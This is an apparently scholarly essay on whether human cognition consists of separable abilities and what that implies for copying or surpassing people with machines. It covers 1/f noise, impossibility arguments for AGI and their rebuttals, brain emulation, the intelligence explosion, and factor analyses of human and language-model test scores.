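The psychologists Van Orden, Holden and Turvey argued in *Self-organization of cognitive performance* (2003) that human cognition is a system without separable components. Their evidence came from variation in how long a person takes to repeat a simple task, variation that most experimenters average out. People reacted to a signal or read single words aloud over a long series of trials, and their response times varied in a pattern called *1/f noise*.

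Any long series of response times can be described as a sum of waves, some repeating every few trials and others over hundreds. If each response is independent of the earlier ones, waves of every frequency have about the same power (the average square of their size). In 1/f noise, power is proportional to 1/f, where f is frequency, so a wave ten times slower has ten times the power. Slow responses are therefore slightly more likely even hundreds of trials after a slow one.

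Van Orden and his colleagues reasoned that a separate component should vary at its own pace, whereas 1/f noise has no characteristic pace. They took the noise as a sign that processes at every timescale were shaping one another, as in a sandpile, where adding one grain may set off a slide of any size. If they were right, a psychologist couldn't split a response time into time spent recognising a word and time spent saying it.

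Wagenmakers, Farrell and Ratcliff replied in *Estimation and interpretation of 1/f^α noise in human cognition* (2004) that a mixture of a few ordinary processes, each with only a short memory, could explain such results. As an artificial example, suppose tiredness, wandering attention and carry-over from recent trials each add an independent amount to the response time, and that all three vary equally but at different speeds. The power of each at frequency f is proportional to c/(c² + f²), where c is 0.001 cycles per trial for the slowest process, 0.01 for the next and 0.1 for the fastest. At those three frequencies, the combined power is 609, 69.8 and 6.09. In true 1/f noise, power falls tenfold at each step. Here it falls by factors of 8.7 and 11.5, so three processes that don't interact produce a pattern that would be hard to tell from 1/f noise in real data.

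A nearly decomposable system could also produce the pattern. In the building above, differences halve about every 21 minutes within a room and about every 35 hours between rooms. A hierarchy with several levels, each about ten times slower than the one below and subject to random disturbances of similar strength, would produce much the same mixture as the three processes.

In a 2005 response, *Human cognition and 1/f scaling*, Van Orden and his colleagues stressed how widespread 1/f noise is in cognition and physiology. This is a fair challenge to explanations made up one task at a time, because it would be odd if every task happened to combine a few processes in the right proportions. It is less of a challenge to the idea that bodies and minds generally have processes at many speeds. The noise fits either view, so an experimenter who wants to decide between them has to change one process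 and see what happens to the others.

### Whether a machine could model the whole

The dispute about noise is about decomposition itself. Another group of arguments is about imitating the whole person, which is a separate matter, because a system might divide neatly into parts that nobody could model, or be inseparable and still easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that imitation is impossible. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

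1. The only way to build a machine at least as intelligent as a human being is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. So a machine as intelligent as a human being is impossible.

They define a complex system as one that gains and loses elements, draws energy from outside, behaves differently in different contexts, and can turn a tiny initial difference into a large one, not merely one with many parts. They think the obstacle is mathematical, and compare hoping to overcome it to hoping to build a perpetual motion machine.

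Herbert Simon had already criticised a similar argument by the physicist Walter Elsasser, who suggested that in a living organism, unlike a crystal, the effects of microscopic structure can't be averaged out, and they eventually spread through the whole cell. Simon replied that Elsasser had ignored near-decomposability, which lets a scientist study slow processes without following every fast one. Whether the same reply works against Landgrebe and Smith depends on how much cellular detail matters to thought. If only the totals matter, a model can leave out most of the detail.

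In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) identifies two arguments in a book, both meant to show that brains aren't computers. According to one, people cope in a world full of complex systems, and if their brains were computers, they could do so only by modelling some of those systems accurately, which no computer can do. Simon replies that "coping" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with an accurate model, people don't cope. For example, they can't tell whether it will rain a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, a computer can use those too.

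The other argument is that the brain is too complex to emulate. Jonathan Simon distinguishes copying a particular brain from producing something of the same general kind. A simulated hurricane can behave as hurricanes do, even though nobody can predict exactly which houses a real one will hit. Similarly, a machine might have human-level intelligence without making every choice that some actual person would make. He compares it to the SP-1200, an early drum machine that couldn't capture all the small irregularities of a human drummer's timing but still made music. He also points out that artificial neural networks are hard to copy exactly unless one knows their exact weights, because a slightly stronger connection can tip one decision and change everything that follows. Being hard to copy exactly therefore doesn't distinguish brains from computers. A hospital, for example, needs diagnoses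 as good as the doctor's, not a prediction of what she would have said on a particular night.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a practical impossibility. They claim that no mathematics could ever model complex systems, but Rapaport thinks their evidence supports only the weaker claim that no known mathematics can. He contrasts their case with the halting problem. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof and appeal instead to the judgment of physicists such as Heisenberg and Feynman. Rapaport likens this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

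He also questions whether a machine needs such a good model. Every model leaves things out, and people act on incomplete knowledge all the time. A self-driving car is worth having if it causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if no one can prove it safe.

Rapaport's distinction doesn't make the problem easy, because a practical impossibility could still stop engineers for centuries. But claims about what is practically impossible can be tested in practice. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably does respond in this way, although he denied that it understands what it is saying. This counts against the assumption that a machine can have a human ability only if its builders have a predictive model of the human who has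 it, though it doesn't show that machines can match human intelligence in general.

### Whether a machine could learn the whole from examples

Engineers can also skip the modelling and train a system on records of what people do. Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to have proved that this is intractable if the aim is human-like or human-level cognition. They call the systems that engineers can build in the short run decoys at best. A problem is *intractable* in this sense if no method can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size. For a case of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs more than 10^30.

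They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under idealised conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation with what a person did in it. Her task, which they call *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn from D, n measures its size, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones in that situation. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. A has to beat that by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Her method may sometimes fail to find such a program, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This standard is very low, so a proof that she can't meet it would be striking.

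The proof is a *reduction*, meaning it shows that a fast method for her task would also give a fast method for another problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. In that problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*, each example pairs a string of zeros and ones with a single zero or one. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts that digit perfectly from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The goal is to determine which is true.

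Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method. Someone could give it these examples, treating each string as a situation and each final digit as the behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect short program exists, her method should, after enough runs, find a program that beats a coin toss. If none exists, no program it finds will do so. The test would quickly show whether a perfect short program exists, which computer scientists believe nobody can do in general. If they are right, then according to the proof, her method can't exist. Their belief is unproved but standard. Perfect-vs-Chance is *NP-hard*, meaning a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, including many that have resisted every attempt so far.

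Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of D changes during the argument. D starts as the distribution of human situations and behaviour, but in the reduction it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. A method might learn from human behaviour but fail on arbitrary strings of digits. The reduction works only if Dr Ingenia's method succeeds on every such distribution, and computer scientists have long known that no method can learn everything.

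Guerzhoy argues that if the proof worked, it would also show that machines can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks learned to classify years ago, because the mathematics would be the same if "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels of photographs". It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level, which is trivial. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, make legal moves, which rules out most arbitrary pairings of positions and moves. A learning system with the right *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, might exploit that structure. Van Rooij may have stated the result more carefully in a talk. According to a report of the talk on the Dutch-language website Neerlandistiek (2024), the theorem holds "without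 additional assumptions on the class of models".

Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof by arguing that people can follow algorithms, so some of their behaviour might be as hard to predict as the output of a cipher. He replies that human working memory is small, so people usually carry out long procedures on paper, and a system trained on the written steps has an easier task than one that sees only the answers. It also isn't clear that people can follow every possible algorithm. He concludes that van Rooij and her colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is unlearnable, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) agrees with him and uses the proof as an example of how stating an argument precisely and formally can expose its flaws.

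Guerzhoy's criticism of what the proof establishes succeeds, but how hard human behaviour is to learn remains an open question. The proof also has no bearing on whether the mind has separable abilities, because it treats behaviour as a single mapping from situations to responses either way.

An example from Herbert Simon shows why separable parts don't guarantee easy learning. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, he will need about five hundred. The dials are equally separate in both cases, but only the clicks let him solve them one at a time. Medical training gives some feedback of this kind, as when an examiner marks the doctor's anatomy paper. Her patient's recovery is more like the safe door opening, because it doesn't show which of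 her abilities made the difference.

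## What separable abilities would imply about copying and surpassing people

An engineer who can't tell which of the doctor's abilities saved the patient could build every ability on the list, copy the doctor's whole brain, or ignore how the doctor works and aim for better results. She could also build a machine that is good at improving machines and hope that its other abilities improve too. Each plan rests on an argument about what machines could do. These arguments depend on different kinds of separability, and the one for self-improvement requires abilities to be linked.

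### Copying one ability at a time

The feature-by-feature approach that Ott described becomes an argument about the whole mind if someone applies it to everything people can do:

1. Human cognition is a set of abilities.
2. Engineers can reproduce each of these abilities in a machine without the others.
3. Putting all the reproduced abilities together in one machine restores the whole.
4. So engineers can reproduce human cognition in a machine.

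Drawing the conclusion from the first two premises alone commits the *fallacy of composition*, which is to infer that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it. (Bennett and Hacker's mereological fallacy goes the other way, from the whole to a part.) Some properties do carry over. A wall is red if every brick in it is red, but a child who can lift every brick can't necessarily lift the wall. Premise 3 is needed to rule out the second kind of case, and premises 1 and 2 don't support it.

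Suppose that treating a patient takes five steps, and that a doctor tested on each step alone gets it right 95% of the time. An engineer builds five machines with the same scores, each passing its result to the next. If their errors are independent, all five steps go right in 0.95^5, or 77%, of cases. The doctor may do better, because a later step can make her doubt an earlier one, as when the patient's face doesn't fit her diagnosis. If she catches and corrects half her errors this way, each step comes out right 97.5% of the time and all five do in 88% of cases, an advantage that testing each step alone would not show.

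A defender could add "catching errors" to the list of abilities. But the doctor catches this error by using her memory, her inference and her reading of his face together, so it is hard to see how a machine could catch errors without those other abilities, as premise 2 requires. A defender could instead follow Cummins and say that the parts must be organised in the right way. That is reasonable, but premise 3 then depends on engineers finding that organisation, and success with the parts is poor evidence that they will.

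Statistical separability doesn't support the argument for copying the mind part by part, because knowing how doctors differ in their abilities doesn't tell an engineer how to build a machine with those abilities. If she builds the abilities in separate systems and then joins them, she needs portability, because each ability has to keep working when connected to unfamiliar systems. If she trains one network on one ability after another, she needs a degree of causal separability, or the later training will damage what the network learned earlier. She could avoid both requirements by training one network on everything at once, but then she would no longer be copying the mind part by part.

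### Copying the whole brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a person without needing a list of separate abilities. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the idea in a 2008 roadmap, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts its distinction between simulation and emulation. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs by any means, while an *emulation* matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

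In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the argument in three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and an emulation would be at least as intelligent as an average human. The argument doesn't require anyone to identify the brain's separate abilities, so it avoids the fallacy of composition. Landgrebe and Smith reject the second premise because they think nobody can model such a complex system. The argument also requires the brain as a whole to be portable, so that it would still work if a computer replaced its cells and something else replaced its body. Finally, the level of detail chosen for the emulation must be nearly independent of what happens at lower levels.

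So far, nobody has come close to this in people. A *connectome*, a map of an animal's neurons and their connections, exists for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 in its brain. Januszewski and Jain (2026) present a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The largest mapped human sample is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its some 16,000 cells. These maps also leave out neural activity, and no one has individually recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Models of the worm can reproduce its zigzag crawl, and models of the fly have predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues scored the leading models on ten dimensions, and none did well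 on all ten. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their work, suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human one a few decades away.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have gone further. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, its model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and controlled a virtual fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* replied that the walking and grooming were routines already programmed into the virtual body, which the brain model only switched on. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* also objected that the model seemed to lack anything like a spinal cord.

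In *The digital sphinx*, a response to such claims, researchers in Seattle connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained additional networks to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the walking didn't show that anyone had emulated a fly's brain. The researchers thought a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the networks they had added. One reviewer asked them to test this. Another pointed out that crawling and walking both depend on rhythms, so the worm's wiring may have contributed something. The same doubt applies to any claim that an ability is portable, because when the ability seems to work in a new system, that system or the connection to it may be producing the behavior.

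Newer models rely less on additions of this kind. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses untrained wiring that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The subtitle of *The cyborg fly* (2026) is "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins". If that holds up, a fly's reflexes are easier to transfer to engineered actuators than its coordination is.

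According to the whole-organism objection, a brain is not enough, and even research on flies gives this some support. Proteins in the male's seminal fluid make a female fly reject other males for a while after mating and lay more eggs. Hungry flies often prefer cooler places than well-fed ones do. A brain model with no body would need another source for the proteins and the hunger. A wiring diagram also misses some of the signals within the nervous system. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often took routes that the diagram didn't predict, because neurons also send chemical signals outside their direct connections. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation must include hormones, the brain's supporting cells or the whole body, and they expect experiments to settle the question.

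An engineer can respond by emulating the body too. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a hypothetical human emulation with a virtual body, which could have virtual hormones and a virtual stomach. That would answer an objector who thinks the body matters because of its effects on behaviour. It might not satisfy Thompson, who could say that a simulated stomach is never really empty, so nothing is at stake for the emulation when it looks for food.

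Even a perfect copy of the doctor would be no better than the doctor. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, more accurate emulation doesn't bring more intelligence. A copy could run faster, and at ten times her speed it would finish a year's reading in about five weeks, though its patients would recover no faster. Engineers might also try to improve the copy's memory without changing its judgement. That would require causal separability, which the argument for emulation did not.

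### Surpassing people by another route

A machine can outperform the doctor without copying her. The British statistician I. J. Good, whom Chalmers quotes, defined an *ultraintelligent machine* in 1965 as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions are about performance and don't require a machine to work as people do.

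Chess shows how different surpassing a person can be from copying one. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to about 200 million positions a second. No person plays chess that way, and Deep Blue didn't need a person's eyesight, ambition or fear of losing. The result didn't depend on whether Kasparov's skill was separable from the rest of him. Similarly, a machine might make better diagnoses than the doctor even if her skill at diagnosis is inseparable from her memory and her worry about her patients.

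This argument therefore doesn't depend on any of the three kinds of separability in people. It does depend on separating the task from the person, so that we can say what counts as doing it well without mentioning who does it. The rules of chess make that easy. An essay in The Hinternet, an online magazine, objects that calling a task purely intellectual already cuts it off from the people who had their own reasons for doing it. One of its examples is a boy who won a world competition in adding four-digit numbers at speed, a feat that the essay says had at least as much to do with his hormones as with his neurons. That may well explain why he practised and why winning mattered to him, but the correct answer to a sum is the same whether a boy or a calculator works it out.

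The objection has more force when the motive is part of what people want. A scan or an operation can show whether a diagnosis was right, whatever the motive behind it. But if a frightened man wants company from someone who cares what happens to him, a machine that says the right things without caring hasn't done the same thing better than a person would. It may still do him good, and he may prefer it to being alone.

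The comparison with chess also fails because Good and Bostrom defined superiority across all or nearly all domains, and chess is only one. Kasparov could explain a move to a child or notice that his opponent looked ill, and Deep Blue could do neither. A collection of machines that each beat people at one task would still need something to choose between them and combine their results, which brings back premise 3 of the argument from parts. The comparison with flight has a similar limit. An airliner is faster than any swift and carries far more, but it can't catch insects, land on a twig or produce another airliner, so whether it surpasses the swift at flying depends on which of these abilities count. For work such as medicine, it is partly an empirical question how far high scores on separate tasks amount to being able to do the job.

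### Raising one ability to raise others

I. J. Good thought that superiority in one activity would lead to improvement in the others. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers reworked the argument so that it doesn't assume intelligence is a single thing. He writes of cognitive capacities, but his examples include narrow abilities such as programming.

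Chalmers begins with a *self-amplifying* ability, G. People can build machines with more of it than they have, and each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build machines with G. Programming is one of his candidates. If every generation of machines has 10% more of G than the last, G grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations, since 1.1^49 is about 107. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, G never rises by more than about 21% in total. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't adequately supported.

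An explosion in programming alone would matter much less than one that also reached science, war or peacemaking. So Chalmers adds a link between G and some other ability, H, that people care about. For every level y of H, there must be a level x of G such that any machine *a* of the relevant type satisfies

if G(a) > x, then H(a) > y.

The link can be quite weak. Suppose G and H both start at 1. If H = 1 + log₁₀ G, a hundredfold rise in G only triples H, but H has no ceiling, so the condition holds. If H = 2 − 1/G, the same rise takes H to 1.99, and H never reaches 2 however much G grows, so the condition fails. If the two abilities are completely separable in these machines, H stays at 1 whatever happens to G.

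The more independent human abilities are, the easier it is for machines to copy them one at a time, but the less explosive improvement in one will improve the others. Someone who expects machines to acquire every human ability separately can't also assume that a machine that becomes brilliant at programming will become wise as a result.

Correlations between people's test scores don't establish the link that Chalmers needs. Two scores can be correlated only because the abilities they measure share a part, as with the doctors' scores for recall and reading faces. A designer who improved only the part specific to programming would then not improve scientific reasoning. Chalmers warns that correlations found in people may not hold in artificial systems, though his argument requires them to hold only in some type of system that designers could keep building.

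He also has a fallback, which requires only that G be linked to the ability to *create* systems with H. A machine with no bedside manner might design another machine that had one. Complete separability within each machine wouldn't rule this out, and it might even help, because the designer could work on bedside manner without disturbing anything else. But the fallback still needs a link between skill at programming and knowing how to build whatever else people care about.

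In a piece for IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers's talk on the subject didn't specify G, the abilities linked to it, or the mapping between them. The published paper does suggest programming for G and specific kinds of reasoning for H. But it doesn't specify the mapping, which determines whether H has a ceiling, as the two formulas for H show.

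### If the whole-organism objection is true

If human abilities could exist only as aspects of a whole living person, the consequences for the four arguments would be very different.

| Argument | What the objection would refute | What it would leave standing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by parts | The premise that engineers can reproduce each human ability alone | Machines that do many of the same tasks by other means |
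| Copying the whole brain | The claim that a brain without its body is enough | Emulation of the entire organism, unless only a living thing can have human abilities |
| Surpassing by another route | Superiority at activities whose value depends on who does them | Superiority wherever people can judge the result by itself |
| Raising linked abilities | The inference from links between human abilities to links in machines | An explosion in whatever abilities are linked in the machines themselves |

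Emulation is the hardest case to judge, because the objection has several forms. If the body matters only through its effects on the brain, engineers could in principle emulate those effects. If having human abilities requires being alive, no emulation would have them, even if it behaved exactly like the doctor. Chalmers sets this kind of dispute aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. He points out that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent.

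To refute the argument from performance, an objector must also claim that only a living human being can achieve what people achieve. Hanna makes that claim, but machines' success at chess counts against it as a general rule. Hospitals need staff both to sit with a frightened patient and to find the cause of his bleeding, and the claim is more plausible for the first task than for the second.

The objection also implies that human abilities are closely linked, but this doesn't help Chalmers if the links come from having a living body, because they then give no reason to expect the same links in a machine without one. A neural network that stores all its abilities in the same weights may have its own links between them, and researchers can look for those directly.

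## How test scores group, in people and in machines

The oldest way to look for links between abilities is to give many people the same tests and see which scores rise and fall together. Psychologists have done this for more than a century, and researchers now do it with language models too. The results show how statistically separable abilities are, but people often infer more than that from them.

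### From correlations to factors

*Factor analysis* is a method for explaining the correlations between every pair of tests with a smaller number of hidden quantities, called *factors*. Each person has some amount of each factor, and each test has a *loading* on each factor, which measures how strongly that factor affects the score. Any variation in scores that the factors don't explain counts as specific to the test, including luck on the day.

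Suppose a few hundred people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with puzzles. If a single factor explains these correlations, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. The squared loading of vocabulary is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The loadings of arithmetic and puzzles are 0.7 and 0.6. Three loadings can usually reproduce the three correlations among three tests. But ten tests have 45 correlations and only ten loadings on a single factor, so one factor may fail to reproduce them all, in which case the analyst adds more factors.

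A squared loading gives the share of the variation in a test that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, averaging about 50%. Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which would give 66% for the same three tests. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this method does not account for errors or quirks that affect only one test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

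In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, accounted for this. Psychologists have found the same pattern many times since. A single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many different tests is called a *general factor*. In people's scores, the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The general factor doesn't depend much on the choice of tests, since general factors from independently constructed sets of tests have correlated above 0.95.

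A general factor doesn't fully explain why some test scores cluster together. Vocabulary and general knowledge, for example, may correlate more closely than the general factor predicts. The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, which some researchers have also used to define human-level AI, accounts for such clusters by arranging abilities in a hierarchy. The general factor is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned) are in the middle, and narrow abilities are at the bottom. Among doctors, knowledge of drugs would probably correlate more closely with knowledge of anatomy than with skill at unfamiliar puzzles. Human abilities are therefore only partly separable statistically, because one score helps to predict the others, though not very precisely.

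### A general factor without a general ability

Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, from *psychological g*, a single capacity inside each person that causes those correlations. Psychometric g is well established, but psychological g is a hypothesis, and psychologists have found several ways to explain the correlations without it.

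Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, published one in 1916. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent elements. Each person is strong in some and weak in others, and each test draws on a random selection. If one test draws on 40% of the elements and another on 50%, they use 400 and 500 elements, and about 200 of these will be the same ones. If all the elements count equally, the expected correlation between the tests is

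200 / √(400 × 500) ≈ 0.45.

More generally, two tests that draw on fractions p and q of the elements have an expected correlation of √(pq), which here is √(0.4 × 0.5). A single factor with loadings √p and √q would produce the same correlation, since √p × √q = √(pq). Factor analysis would therefore yield a general factor, even if no element were used in every test. The abilities would still not be easy to separate, because destroying the 400 elements used in the first test would also destroy 200 of the 500 used in the second.

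In 2006, Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed *mutualism*, the theory that abilities can start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others grow. Reading gives a child more to reason about, and better reasoning helps her follow harder books. In a much simplified version, a child's reading would reach level a on its own and her reasoning would reach level b, with a and b varying equally and independently across children. If each ability also gains a quarter of the other's final level, reading ends at x = a + 0.25y and reasoning at y = b + 0.25x. Across many children, x and y will then have a correlation of 0.47.

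*Process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model, but it gives some processes a much larger role than others. Every test needs processes suited to its material, such as words or shapes. Many tests also need the same general processes, which keep attention on the task and hold information in mind. Skill with the material can't make up for a failure in these general processes. Suppose someone stays focused on only half the questions in a test and gets the rest wrong. If her chance of solving a question she is focused on rises from 60% to 90%, her score rises from 30% to 45%. If she stayed focused on 90% of the questions, the same improvement would take her from 54% to 81%. Poor focus limits her scores on all sorts of tests, so they tend to be low together.

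All these theories predict positive correlations, but they differ on what copying an ability would require. If abilities depend on one another only while they develop, an engineer could in principle copy an adult's reasoning without copying the adult's ability to read. If Kovacs and Conway are right, the engineer would also have to supply something that performs the function of attention. On Thomson's model, the engineer would have to copy a scattered set of elements, many of which are also used in other abilities. The engineer can't tell from a general factor which of these cases applies.

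### Language models as test-takers

To apply these methods to AI, researchers treat each language model as a person and each *benchmark*, a standard set of questions or tasks, as a test. Kearns describes two early attempts. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the factors were far from independent. With so few models, the statistical fit was below the usual standard in social science.

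Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 models, removed redundant ones to leave 591, and tried to sort the tests into abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. No version of this grouping fitted the scores acceptably. They did get an acceptable fit with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They thought the scores were better described as achievement than as intelligence.

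Newer models show much the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark loaded on this factor above 0.76. They also gave ten models adapted versions of three neuropsychological tests. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on general benchmarks. But scores on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average, so the general factor may partly reflect which tests researchers usually choose.

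People and models can also get similar scores on a test but find different parts of it hard. In one of the tests, the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the pictures. A test that mostly measures memory in people may therefore measure something else in a machine.

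The number of factors also depends on the analyst's choices. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors. They chose that number using conventional cut-offs and don't claim that it is the only correct one. Some of the groupings are surprising. Arithmetic shares a factor with a summarising task, apparently because both require exactness, while two sets of factual questions belong to different factors. But the method assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, and rotating them would fit the same scores equally well, just as turning the grid lines on a map doesn't move any towns. Anyone who wants to treat the factors as parts of a mind therefore needs some reason other than fit to prefer one rotation to another.

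### Whether the general factor is fading

Krakauer analysed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, partly because later models were better than early ones at everything. When he removed each benchmark's average improvement over time, the figure fell to 77%.

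Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 64% among models released after that. He attributes the decline to developers no longer following a single recipe and beginning to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length, write code or use tools.

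These results come from very few models. The first two groups had seven each and the last had four, which was too few to test for a second factor. No second factor passed the test in any group that was large enough. Rising scores could also explain the decline. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the first group and the second, and as models approach full marks, the remaining differences between them are small and depend more on chance, which lowers the correlations.

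Krakauer also sees trade-offs beneath the general factor. After he removes the first component, programming and graduate science correlate at −0.68, and he concludes that models improve at some tasks at the expense of others. But much of this follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks load almost equally on the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model above its average on one test must be below it on another. If the five remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be −0.25, and Krakauer's is −0.24. Individual pairs may still be informative, such as competition mathematics and graduate science, which keep a correlation of 0.59. But the negative average doesn't show that improving at one task makes a model worse at another.

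### Differences between systems and parts within one

Even a strong general factor is weak evidence about how abilities are organised inside a single model. Across people, left and right leg lengths are almost perfectly correlated, and one factor, overall size, accounts for nearly all the variation in both, but a person can still lose one leg and keep the other.

Neural networks' scores on two tests can be correlated even when the abilities being tested are separate. Suppose every network in a sample had one set of weights for chemistry and a completely separate set for poetry, and larger networks had more of both. Chemistry and poetry scores would rise together across the sample, but an engineer could delete the poetry weights from any network without affecting its chemistry. Training data could also make the scores rise together, because a developer who collects more text will usually collect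 more about chemistry and more poems. Conversely, a thousand copies of one network would all get the same scores, so there would be no correlations to analyse even if the abilities inside each copy were entangled.

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of question, from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm, to find out how much of the pattern is due to size. The average correlation between scores on different kinds of question was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of weights in each model. Size therefore explains some of the pattern, but much of it has other causes, including training data.

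An ordinary factor analysis of these scores produced a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. Size predicts nearly half of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns regards it as largely a stand-in for size. In an improved analysis that let size influence the factors, the dominant factor split into two large ones with 41% and 36%. But Kearns had also stretched the scale near both ends in this analysis, because scores can't go above 100% or, on average, much below the level of guessing. On a test with four options per question, a rise from 95% to 99% then counts as much as a rise from 50% to 79%. When Kearns stretched the scale but left size out, the dominant factor still split, into 41% and 37%, so the stretching seems to have caused the split. The number of large factors therefore depends partly on how researchers scale the scores.

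Chalmers's argument about self-improving machines depends on a link between one ability and others. If larger networks are better at nearly everything, machines that improve by enlarging their networks may well have such a link, but machines that improve only their programming may not.

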